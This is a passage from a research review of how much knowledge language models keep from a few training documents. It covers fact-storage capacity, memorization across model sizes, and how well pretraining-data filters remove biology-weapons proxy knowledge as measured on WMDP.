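On new queries for the same pages, the smallest model's score fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after sixteen, barely above where it had started, while the largest model reached 22.1% after two, so repetition did not make up for size. The small model had learned which address went with which string of words, and the larger one had learned a bit more about the pages. A developer who relies on extra repetitions to make a small model behave like a large one could run into the same problem, although web addresses are not facts.

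Chang and colleagues compared forgetting in models of two sizes, but their repeats were only 100 steps apart. None of these studies measures how much of a fact models of different sizes retain between a few widely scattered exposures. Researchers could find out whether a larger model starts with a higher peak, loses less of it, or both by repeating Banaei and colleagues' experiment with a model of 7 billion or 70 billion parameters and adding questions about the inserted documents.

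### Traces that outlast answers

A model can retain something of a fact after it loses the ability to answer questions about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact and then ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. Afterward, the model could answer questions about the first fact only 8% to 9% of the time if the later facts were taught as repeated statements, compared with 44% to 48% if they were taught through varied examples. How the first fact was taught made almost no difference. In both cases, the typical probability of the original statement stayed higher than before the model learned it.

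A model can also recover facts it seemed to have forgotten. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained a model on invented facts, then only on new ones. The model's accuracy on the old facts collapsed, then recovered even though it never saw them again, and then began a slower, more lasting decline. Evidently, some of the initial collapse occurred because the model couldn't access facts it still stored.

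Both experiments use concentrated training on a few facts, which is harsher than the ordinary text that follows a residual document in pretraining. Even so, their results make it risky to infer from a wrong answer that the documents containing the fact had no effect. Later training doesn't necessarily remove that effect either. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through its developer's full post-training, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained.

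## How storage capacity and corpus size decide which facts are kept

A model's parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. When a corpus contains more than that, the model retains only some of the facts, so the effect of a hazardous document left in the corpus depends partly on what else the corpus contains. Developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together, which adds capacity but also adds text that competes for it.

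### Measuring capacity in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies, the model for the ones that Gu and colleagues later mixed into web text. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. With 200 possible cities, knowing the right one is worth log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The amount a model has stored depends on the probability it gives to the right answer:

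bits stored = log₂(number of possible answers) + log₂(probability of the right answer)

A model that guesses among 200 cities gives the right one a probability of 1/200 and has stored nothing, while a model that gives it a probability of 1/2 has stored 6.6 bits. A complete biography comes to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The total bits stored for all the people, divided by the number of parameters, is the model's capacity in bits per parameter. The measure excludes the rest of each sentence because average loss mostly reflects ordinary English.

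Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on biographies, covering up to 20 million people. When there were more people than a model could hold, it stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person, and never more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could largely answer the same questions about the other half, which shows that the stored knowledge was usable.

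Mixture-of-experts models stored nearly as much for their total size as standard models. One with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity per parameter was 1.3 times lower than a standard model's, or 1.5 times lower after 100 exposures. This fits Li's finding that total size predicts knowledge of obscure facts better than active size. Reducing precision to 8 bits per parameter did not lower capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Such compression may affect rare knowledge most. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily compressed small models could still write rare words they could no longer define.

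In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter with models of up to 20 million parameters. They trained on strings of 64 random tokens, each string containing 704 bits of information. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Too few exposures also left capacity unused in this study. With 8 million strings, the model saw each one about 256 times and stored little more than half of what it could hold.

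*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied a similar test to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a trained model. An adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. On the largest datasets, several adapters scored zero because they learned the general statistics of the random tokens but didn't learn any single string well enough for it to count as memorized.

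### From parameters to a number of facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. A biography takes about 50 bits including the name, so the model can store roughly 40 million biographies, or 200 million separate facts. With 100 exposures to each person instead of 1,000, it can store about 20 million biographies.

By this measure, a few hazardous facts take up almost no space. Storing the opening years of 1,000 lighthouses, each drawn from 200 possible years, takes 7,600 bits, less than 1/250,000 of the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Yet BLOOM-176B, which is 25 times that size, correctly answered only a quarter of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its pretraining data.

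One reason real models fall so far short is that most facts never get 100 exposures, let alone 1,000. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, studied this with real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as each company's legal representative and longitude. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts of which it could reproduce 95%. Capacity grew in a straight line with model size, and rose with the number of passes through the data, E, until it leveled off at around 1,000 passes:

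capacity = C* − a · e^(−bE)

Here C* is the most the model can ever store, and a and b are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could store almost nothing accurately.

This seems to support the view that a handful of documents is too few, but the 95% rule makes it a strict test. A model that had learned a third of the facts after 20 passes would still count as having stored nothing. The models were also small (at most half a billion parameters), and most were trained from scratch, with no knowledge of language to build on.

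Lu and colleagues estimated that storing all 15 billion statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, or about 67 parameters per fact. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, each fact would take up 67 bits, whereas an invented birth date needs 16. Real facts therefore seem to take up several times as much capacity, although some of Wikidata's values are long names that contain more information than a date.

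Models also store some facts twice. When Lu and colleagues taught a model to give each company's registration number and also to name the company from its number, this took as much capacity as two unrelated sets of facts. General skills take up capacity too, so models that were also learning to judge the sentiment of product reviews kept fewer facts. Facts that follow a pattern take up less capacity. For example, a model can often guess the longitude of a company it has never seen if the company's name includes a region.

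The largest loss comes from other rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li took one-eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies and the rest from filler biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. After 100 exposures to each useful person, the model's capacity for the useful biographies was 20 times lower than without the filler. It was 3 times lower after 300 exposures and only 1.3 times lower after 1,000. Filler that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity. The loss therefore depends on how much new information the competing text contains, not on its length.

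Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a site name such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. If a corpus keeps such names, a residual document from a site full of reliable facts may be easier to learn than the same text from an obscure forum.

These experiments still give every useful fact the same number of exposures. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), also used 100 exposures throughout. It acknowledges that unequal exposures would be more realistic, but warns that results could then depend heavily on how the rare samples are formatted. This concern applies to residual documents because they are rare samples.

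### Storage per page

A language model has little room to store a typical page of its training corpus. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a page of 1,000 tokens, which is enough to pick one answer out of four.

Compute-optimal training uses 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of any size 0.18 bits of storage per token. Enlarging the model and the corpus in proportion therefore doesn't change the storage available for the average page. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text, memorization of individual passages rose with model size and fell with corpus size, consistent with this arithmetic.

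A model uses more of its storage for whatever reduces its loss the most, rather than dividing it evenly between pages. Gu and colleagues studied this uneven allocation.

### The critical share

Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of web text and biographies of 320,000 invented people, and varied the share of the biographies:

| Biographies' share of the text | Facts the model learned |
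|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.4%, so the model had learned nothing at a share of 20%. The change was sharper in a model with 410 million parameters trained on facts about four times as many people. It learned almost nothing at a share of 30%, but learned 80% of the facts at a share of 40%. Below the critical share, training longer helped little because the number of steps needed rose at least exponentially as the share fell.

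Gu and colleagues explain this as a choice about where to spend each bit of storage. Suppose that a fact accounts for a share f of the predictions a model has to make. Spending one bit on that fact lowers the average loss by f. The model could spend the same bit on web text instead, where loss falls with model size N as A/N^α, so one more bit lowers it by roughly αA/N^(α+1). (This treats capacity as proportional to N and web text as nearly the whole corpus.) The fact is worth storing only if

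f > αA / N^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so using more capacity on them brings less benefit, and rarer facts become worth storing. Huang and colleagues' utility rule works in much the same way. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts that the critical share is inversely proportional to N^1.283. The experiment with biographies of unequal frequency gave a reasonably close exponent of 1.15, which earlier sections used.

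The frequency threshold applies to each fact, so a dataset with fewer facts can reach it more easily. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on data that was 20% biographies. With biographies of 1.28 million people, the model learned none of the facts. When they kept only 720,000 of those people and repeated their biographies more often to fill the same 20%, it learned 40% of the facts. With 800,000 people, it learned about 1%.

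Filtering could increase a model's exposure to the hazardous documents that the filter misses. Developers sometimes give a small, high-quality collection a fixed share of the training mixture and repeat it as needed. If a filter removes part of that collection and the developer keeps the share fixed, the model trains on each remaining document more often. Filtering ordinary web text has little of this effect, because the corpus is so large that the model rarely trains on a page twice.

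Gu and colleagues also varied the batch size fourfold and found that how often a fact appeared per token mattered, not how often it appeared per step. Smaller batches did slightly better at the higher shares. These results weaken the concern, suggested by Chang and colleagues' results, that proxy runs with small batches would forget rare facts sooner.

Some evidence suggests that the relation also holds for real facts. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. In each family, the popularity at which a model reached 60% accuracy generally fell as a power of model size. The relation is loose, though. When they used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% range from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

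### What the critical share means for a small residue

The number of exposures a model needs is the critical share multiplied by the size of the corpus, D:

exposures needed ∝ D / N^1.15

For a model ten times as large, the number falls if the corpus grows less than 14-fold and rises if it grows more.

In the earlier example of the minor poet's birthplace, the small model needs 50 exposures and the filter leaves 20 documents, each good for one exposure. For a model ten times as large, the result also depends on whether a larger corpus adds new sources:

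| Corpus compared with the small run | Exposures needed | Documents left if the larger corpus adds no new sources | Documents left if they grow with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 times | 35 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 times | 350 | 20 | 2,000 |

If the larger corpus adds no new documents stating the birthplace, the extra text protects the developer. The larger model learns the birthplace from the original corpus but not from one ten times the size. If the number of such documents grows in proportion to the corpus, the extra text gives no protection, because the fact's share of the text stays the same while the critical share falls as models get larger. A model just over twice the size of the small one would then be large enough to learn the birthplace, however much text it trained on.

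The formula is more reliable for comparing model sizes than for predicting the number of exposures a model needs. In the experiment with 320,000 people, the 70-million-parameter model had an even chance of learning a fact when it saw each biography about once every 75 million tokens. Scaling that interval to BLOOM-176B's size with the exponent of 1.15 gives about 600 billion tokens, more than BLOOM's entire training run. The formula therefore predicts that BLOOM would learn most facts from a single exposure, but BLOOM's accuracy curve suggests that it needed about 1,000.

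The theory may be this far off because it describes a model that has trained long enough to make the best use of its storage, while a single exposure may be too little training whatever the model's capacity. Real facts are also harder to learn than uniform biographies, and BLOOM had to answer questions instead of completing familiar sentences. There may well be a minimum number of exposures that extra capacity can't reduce, in which case the threshold would stop falling at some model size. None of these experiments shows where that minimum is.

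### What more text does for each document

A larger corpus adds facts that compete for a model's storage capacity, which fits the weaker memorization in Hubble models trained on more text. Training on more text also improves a model's language ability, which may help it learn more from each document.

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, found signs of this for rare words. They tested eight model designs with about 125 million parameters, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. For the main test of meaning, they took two sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swapped nouns between them. A model passes if it gives the sensible version a higher probability than the swapped one. The actual test words occurred anywhere from once to more than 512 times in the training text. Other tests covered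 grammar.

At the same number of occurrences, models trained on the larger corpus did better on the rarest words. A word that occurs twice is ten times as diluted in 100 million words as in 10 million, but the models' better general competence more than made up for this. Algayres and colleagues suggest that the extra text helps a model make better use of context.

The benefit of a larger corpus was less clear for meaning than for grammar. Between the most and least frequent words, average accuracy fell by 20.8 points with the small corpus and 16.3 with the large one. On the test of meaning alone, it fell by 31.9 and 29.1 points, respectively. Using a rare word sensibly is also easier than knowing an arbitrary fact, such as a birthplace, because the word's parts and the surrounding grammar give clues to its meaning.

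The corpora were also tiny. A model trained on 10 million words is still learning basic English, so ten times as much text improves it greatly. Even the larger corpus has only about one token per parameter, which leaves much of the model's storage unused, so rare words face little competition for it. At normal training scales, the balance probably shifts toward dilution. Chang and colleagues' models gained no more from an exposure late in pretraining than from one early on, which suggests that the benefit of general competence stops growing early. Dilution keeps increasing as long as the added text contains new information. Algayres and colleagues say that the combined effect of a larger model and a larger corpus is still unclear.

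The subject of the added text probably matters too. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, learning a company's type made the matching type code easier to learn, while unrelated facts about the same company interfered with each other. A billion tokens of celebrity biographies would mostly compete with a residual document for storage, whereas the same amount of text on a closely related science, which filters are usually designed to keep, could make the document easier to learn.

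## Whether verbatim memorization in small models foretells that in large ones

Copies of a passage are much easier to count than exposures to a fact, so studies of verbatim memorization show most clearly how the number of exposures a model needs depends on its size. One of these studies directly tested whether small models can be used to predict what a large one will memorize.

### Extracting passages from models of different sizes

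*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and all trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. The researchers took passages from the Pile, gave a model everything except the last 50 tokens, and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. A passage counted as extractable only if all 50 tokens matched the original.

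A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages, so the sample included equal numbers from each range of copy counts. In this sample, every tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, and models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share that the largest model reproduced from 33% to 65%. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed only 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so guessing likely continuations explains little of the result.

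The 19-point gain was measured on a sample full of repeated text. When Carlini and colleagues instead picked passages at random and used prompts of 950 tokens, the largest model reproduced 7% of them and the smallest 4%.

Data preparation can also affect memorization more than model size does. The OPT models were trained on a collection that overlaps with the Pile but has fewer duplicates, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether deduplication or other differences in the data caused this. Either way, a proxy run is a poor guide to memorization in the full-sized run if the two runs' text is prepared differently.

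Exact matching can also distort comparisons between sizes. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but exact matches were too rare in the smaller model for a stable comparison. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that exact matching misses more near-copies as models grow. For passages from *The Great Gatsby* that only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could reproduce, the exact wording typically accounted for 13% of the probability of producing the passage or a close variant. The difference between small and large models may therefore be wider than exact matching suggests, at least for some texts.

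### Faster learning and a higher floor

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, used a looser definition, counting a token as memorized if it was the model's first choice given the preceding text. Their measure is therefore next-token accuracy on the training data. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Larger models reached 90% accuracy in fewer passes, even at the same learning rate. Size made almost no difference to how soon models reached 40%, presumably because much of that accuracy came from common words and grammar that any model learns quickly.

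Tirumala and colleagues studied forgetting by inserting a batch of new text once and then resuming normal training. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly, then levelled off at a floor that was higher in larger models. They conclude that larger models forget less. But larger models also predict more tokens correctly in text they have never seen, so the floor would rise with size even if no model retained anything from the batch. So the result adds little to the suggestive evidence from Chang and colleagues' experiments that larger models forget facts more slowly.

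### What small Pythia models miss

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could use a small model to predict which sequences a large one would memorize. They used Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly.

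They treated each smaller model's result as a prediction about the model with 12 billion parameters. Precision is the share of the small model's memorized sequences that the large model also memorized. Coverage is the share of the large model's memorized sequences that the small model had memorized too:

| Parameters of the smaller model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
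| 160 million | 94.8% | 28.9% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1 billion | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If a small model memorizes a sequence, the large one almost certainly will too, but the large model also memorizes many sequences that the small one does not. Of every 1,000 sequences that the largest model memorized, the 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 446 and the 70-million-parameter model missed 803. This is the pattern to expect if larger models need fewer copies of a sequence to memorize it, because many sequences would then have enough copies for the large model but too few for the small one.

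Biderman and colleagues argue that misses are worse than false alarms. A false alarm leads a developer to abandon or change a cheap run that would have been fine, whereas after a miss the developer pays for the full-sized run and ends up with a model that has memorized the sensitive text. They therefore advise against using much smaller models to predict what a large model will memorize.

A negative result is still worth something. Suppose that the large model memorizes 1% of all passages. If the 1.4-billion-parameter model has not memorized a given passage, the chance that the large one will is

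1% × (1 − 0.554) / (share of passages the small model has not memorized) ≈ 0.45%

The test cuts the risk for one passage by about half. That may be enough for a single page, but a filter can miss thousands. Among 10,000 such passages, the large model would memorize about 100, and the test would miss 45 of them.

A real proxy run would probably do even worse than these figures. The small Pythia models trained on as much text as the largest one, whereas a compute-optimal model with 1.4 billion parameters would train on only about 28 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many. Its training data would contain fewer copies of most passages and omit others entirely. On the other hand, a developer who trains the large model on more text than the small one may dilute some of the passages that the small model missed.

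### Early checkpoints

Stopping the large run early to test it does not solve the problem. Biderman and colleagues compared partly trained versions of the 12-billion-parameter model with the final one, using only sequences from the first 16% of training, which every version had seen:

| Share of training completed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
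| 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

The large model's checkpoint at 16% of training predicted its final memorization about as well as a fully trained model with 1 billion parameters, which costs half as much as training the large model to that point. Coverage passed 90% only after most of the training budget had been spent. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher coverage for these checkpoints because of an error in the code.

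A less strict test might give earlier warning. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed individual tokens in Pythia models instead of requiring 32 correct ones in a row. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, a model correctly predicted most tokens in the sequences it would later memorize, and did nearly twice as well on those sequences as on control sequences. Biderman and colleagues likewise suggest that counting correct tokens may be better for studying how memorization develops. It is unclear how well partial memorization in a small model would predict what a large one memorizes.

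Biderman and colleagues also suggest moving sensitive passages to the start of training, so that a short run includes them. They rely on a finding in *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, that a sequence's position in training does not affect whether a model memorizes it. But in Wei and colleagues' timing runs, models forgot texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, which seems to contradict this finding. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the sequences Pythia models memorized have other copies throughout the Pile, so the position of any one copy hardly matters. In any case, a developer can't move residual documents, because a filter able to identify them would have removed them.

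### How much, but not which

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the same passages, mostly for a single pass. The largest model memorized 93% to 95% of the passages that the smallest did, which is close to the precision of the small Pythia models. It also memorized many passages that the smallest did not.

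Excluding passages that a model could already reproduce before fine-tuning, the share memorized grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the data. A model 28 times as large would then memorize roughly 4 to 16 times as many passages. If these include about 94% of the passages the small model memorized, the small model would have memorized only 6% to 26% of the passages the large model did.

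These regular trends make the total amount of memorization fairly easy to forecast. A straight line fitted Carlini and colleagues' four models almost perfectly, so a developer could train several small models and extend the trend to estimate how much a larger one would memorize. But the estimate would not identify which passages the larger model would memorize, and for filtering it matters whether those passages are dangerous.

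Borkar and colleagues did find a way to identify them. They measured how well a model predicts a passage before fine-tuning, and how much one training step on that passage improves the prediction. They then trained a classifier on these measurements and on which passages the smallest model went on to memorize. When they applied the classifier to measurements from the 14-billion-parameter model, it ranked a memorized passage above a non-memorized one 96.5% of the time for web text, 91% for code and 73% for chat logs. But the method requires a large model that has already been pretrained, so it can't replace a proxy run for a model that doesn't exist yet.

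Counting a passage as seen once can also be misleading, because its phrases may appear elsewhere in the data. Borkar and colleagues removed duplicates from the data for their classifier, but phrases from memorized passages still tended to recur elsewhere in the fine-tuning data far more often than phrases from comparable passages that the model did not memorize. After one pass through a million web passages, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorized 0.015% of them.

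### One copy, four copies, sixteen

Pythia's training text contained whatever duplicates were on the web. A passage with many copies may also be a software licence or a list of numbers, which is easy to memorize for other reasons. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their Hubble models by randomly assigning texts to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies and deleting matching documents from the rest of the corpus. Their finding that larger models memorize after fewer copies is therefore good evidence that size itself lowers the number needed.

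They also tested whether anyone could tell from a model's loss that it had trained on a text. The table gives the chance that a text inserted into the 500-billion-token corpus has a lower loss in the 8-billion-parameter model than a similar text that the model never saw. A value of 50% means that the loss gives no information:

| Copies | Passages from obscure books | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|
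| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% |

A single copy barely separates the two groups, in line with the small gain per exposure that Banaei and colleagues measured. Exact reproduction takes more copies than a detectable change in loss does. With Wikipedia passages in the smaller corpus, Wei and colleagues could detect four copies from the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, but the model needed 16 before it reproduced measurably more passages word for word. A developer who checks a proxy model only for exact reproduction would therefore miss the first signs of learning.

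On nearly all tasks, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token one. Either forgetting or competition for storage could explain this dilution. Copies of a text inserted 16 times are about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger, so the model has more time to forget the text between copies.

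These results support part of the view that a handful of documents is too few. Models of up to 8 billion parameters rarely reproduce a passage they have seen once. Carlini and colleagues expect much larger models to reproduce many passages they have seen only a handful of times, but this extends their trend far beyond the sizes they tested.

### When a model can reproduce a passage but not answer

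Verbatim memorization matters for filtering mainly if it indicates what a model knows. An earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series shows that a model can memorize text verbatim without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with the sentences always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

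With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters learned the text almost perfectly after 540 passes. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half, and most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters did essentially no better after 1,350 passes. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Varied wording alone raised it to 41%, and shuffling the same sentences into five orders raised it to 70%.

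To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one version of each biography, the classifiers could read the employer with only 2% accuracy until the words just before it. The model had apparently learned to link the employer to the full combination of birth date, city, university and major, so it could produce the employer only after all of that text. In the model trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost as soon as the person's name appeared.

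Hubble shows a similar gap in ordinary pretraining. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could pick the right personal detail from a list nearly every time when given the rest of the text, but it did much worse when given only the name. The Hubble models could also complete a person's identification number from the full preceding text but not from the name alone, even though the same document contained details they could supply.

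The extreme result probably does not carry over fully to residual documents, because a real corpus also contains other kinds of text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, though it had seen only one version of their biographies. Giving some people several biographies also improved answers about people who had just one. A large web corpus contains many questions and answers, and many differently worded accounts of famous people, so a model may learn to retrieve facts in general, including from a page it has seen in only one wording.

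The number of exposures can also overstate how much practice a model gets at recalling a fact. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on texts containing invented secrets. When the input already contained the secret, a model could learn to copy it and, even after extensive repetition, fail to produce it once the researchers removed it from the input. A model could learn to produce the secret reliably if it had to predict it from the surrounding text. A page that gives a lighthouse's opening year in both its title and its text may therefore provide only one useful exposure, since the model can copy the second mention from the first.

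### When a model can answer but not reproduce a passage

For filtering, the opposite failure is more dangerous. Ten documents left after filtering, each by a different writer, may teach a fact without repeating any sentence often enough for the model to memorize it. A developer testing for verbatim memorization would then not detect that the model had learned the fact.

The evidence that models learn facts from a passage before they can recite it is indirect but fairly convincing. BLOOM-176B answered about a quarter of Kandpal and colleagues' questions that had around 10 relevant documents, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce passages with so few copies. BLOOM was a different model, though, and far larger than the ones Carlini and colleagues tested. Models also seem to memorize the words that carry facts sooner than the rest of a passage. Tirumala and colleagues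 found that a model with 355 million parameters memorized nouns, names and numbers noticeably sooner than verbs and adjectives. A model could therefore learn who built a lighthouse, and when, well before it could reproduce the page.

Paraphrases do not always help, though. Wei and colleagues' models learned personal details from paraphrased biographies, but a model trained on paraphrased exam questions with their answers could not answer the original questions. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too few for a model to generalize on the task, so it only memorizes them.

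Small models may also be unable to use what they have learned. *Pythia* found that accuracy on test tasks depended on how often the relevant terms appeared in pretraining only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after about 45% of training. Smaller models in the family memorized thousands of passages but showed almost no such relationship. A proxy model that small could reproduce a residual page without indicating which facts a larger model could answer questions about.

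## Whether weapons-relevant knowledge is learned like trivia

Most exposure counts come from studies of birthplaces, company records, quiz questions and toy tasks. A birthplace is arbitrary, so little else in a corpus implies it, and one short sentence states it completely. Weapons-relevant knowledge is mostly technical. Harmless papers may each contain part of a technical fact, the fact may make sense only to a reader who knows the field, and a person may need many such facts before any of them is useful. Technical documents are also long, so one that a filter misses can expose a model to dozens of facts. Some of these differences should make the documents left after filtering more dangerous than the research on trivia implies, and others should make them less dangerous.

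### Filtered models on a biology test

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much knowledge survives filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. They targeted proxy knowledge, which is biology that experts consider closely related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

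O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list of 6,178 terms. Its precision was 44%, or 58% when the labelled test set contained no ordinary web pages. The list alone removed 9.4% of the later documents, and adding the classifier cut that share to 5.0%. The list alone had a recall of 98%, but the recall of the two steps together is unknown because they did not publish error rates for the classifier.

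O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a public set of four-option questions written by subject experts. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models scored 50% to 55% when they were given only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model assigns a probability to each answer without being shown the others, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

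| Training data | Options shown together | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword list for web text, both steps for later text | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Both steps throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, so general weakness doesn't explain their low biology scores. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain them either, since extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by about two points each.

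The classifier returned many of the flagged documents to the corpus, yet the scores barely changed. With 868 questions, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. So models seem to learn little of what the test measures from documents that merely share vocabulary with the target subject. But most of the returned documents were presumably harmless, so this is only weak evidence about the hazardous documents that a filter misses.

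### What a score near chance can hide

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options,

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

When the options appear together, the unfiltered model scores 24% after correction for guessing, and the filtered models score 12% to 14%.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained a "medium" model, whose size they did not disclose. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so accuracy above chance fell 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the formula, the share of answers known fell from about 12% to 8%.

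But the formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that knew no answers but could rule out one wrong option on every question would score 33.3%, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored. The average score doesn't show whether a model knows a few facts well or a little about all of them. This difference matters for filtering because a model that knows a few facts well could give someone a dangerous one.

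A model can score at chance and still know some of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter brought accuracy down to 24.4% when the model scored each answer separately, and guessing would give 25%. With 1,076 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, so the true figure could be 27%. The model would then know nearly 3% of the answers, or about 30 facts. The test can therefore show that filtering removed most of a subject, but not that any particular fact is missing.

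A score above chance can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject to confuse them further, but several test scores rose. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess better. The filtered models' results without this training fit that explanation, since the models clearly beat chance only when they could compare the answer options. Filtering also lowered accuracy on the 405 easily guessed questions from 73% to between 49% and 57%, so guessing well seems to take some knowledge of the subject.

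Chen and colleagues also show that a filter's test results can be a poor predictor of its effect. They compared several kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. The best, a large model given written instructions on what to flag, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step to a smaller, fine-tuned classifier, the trained model's hazard score rose slightly. They suggest this is because real web documents differ from the artificial ones. A measured recall of 98% may likewise overstate how much a filter catches in practice.

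Neither group counted how many training documents stated each answer, so their results don't give an exposure threshold. They show that filtering lowers average knowledge of a technical subject, as the research on trivia would predict.

### Relearning a filtered subject

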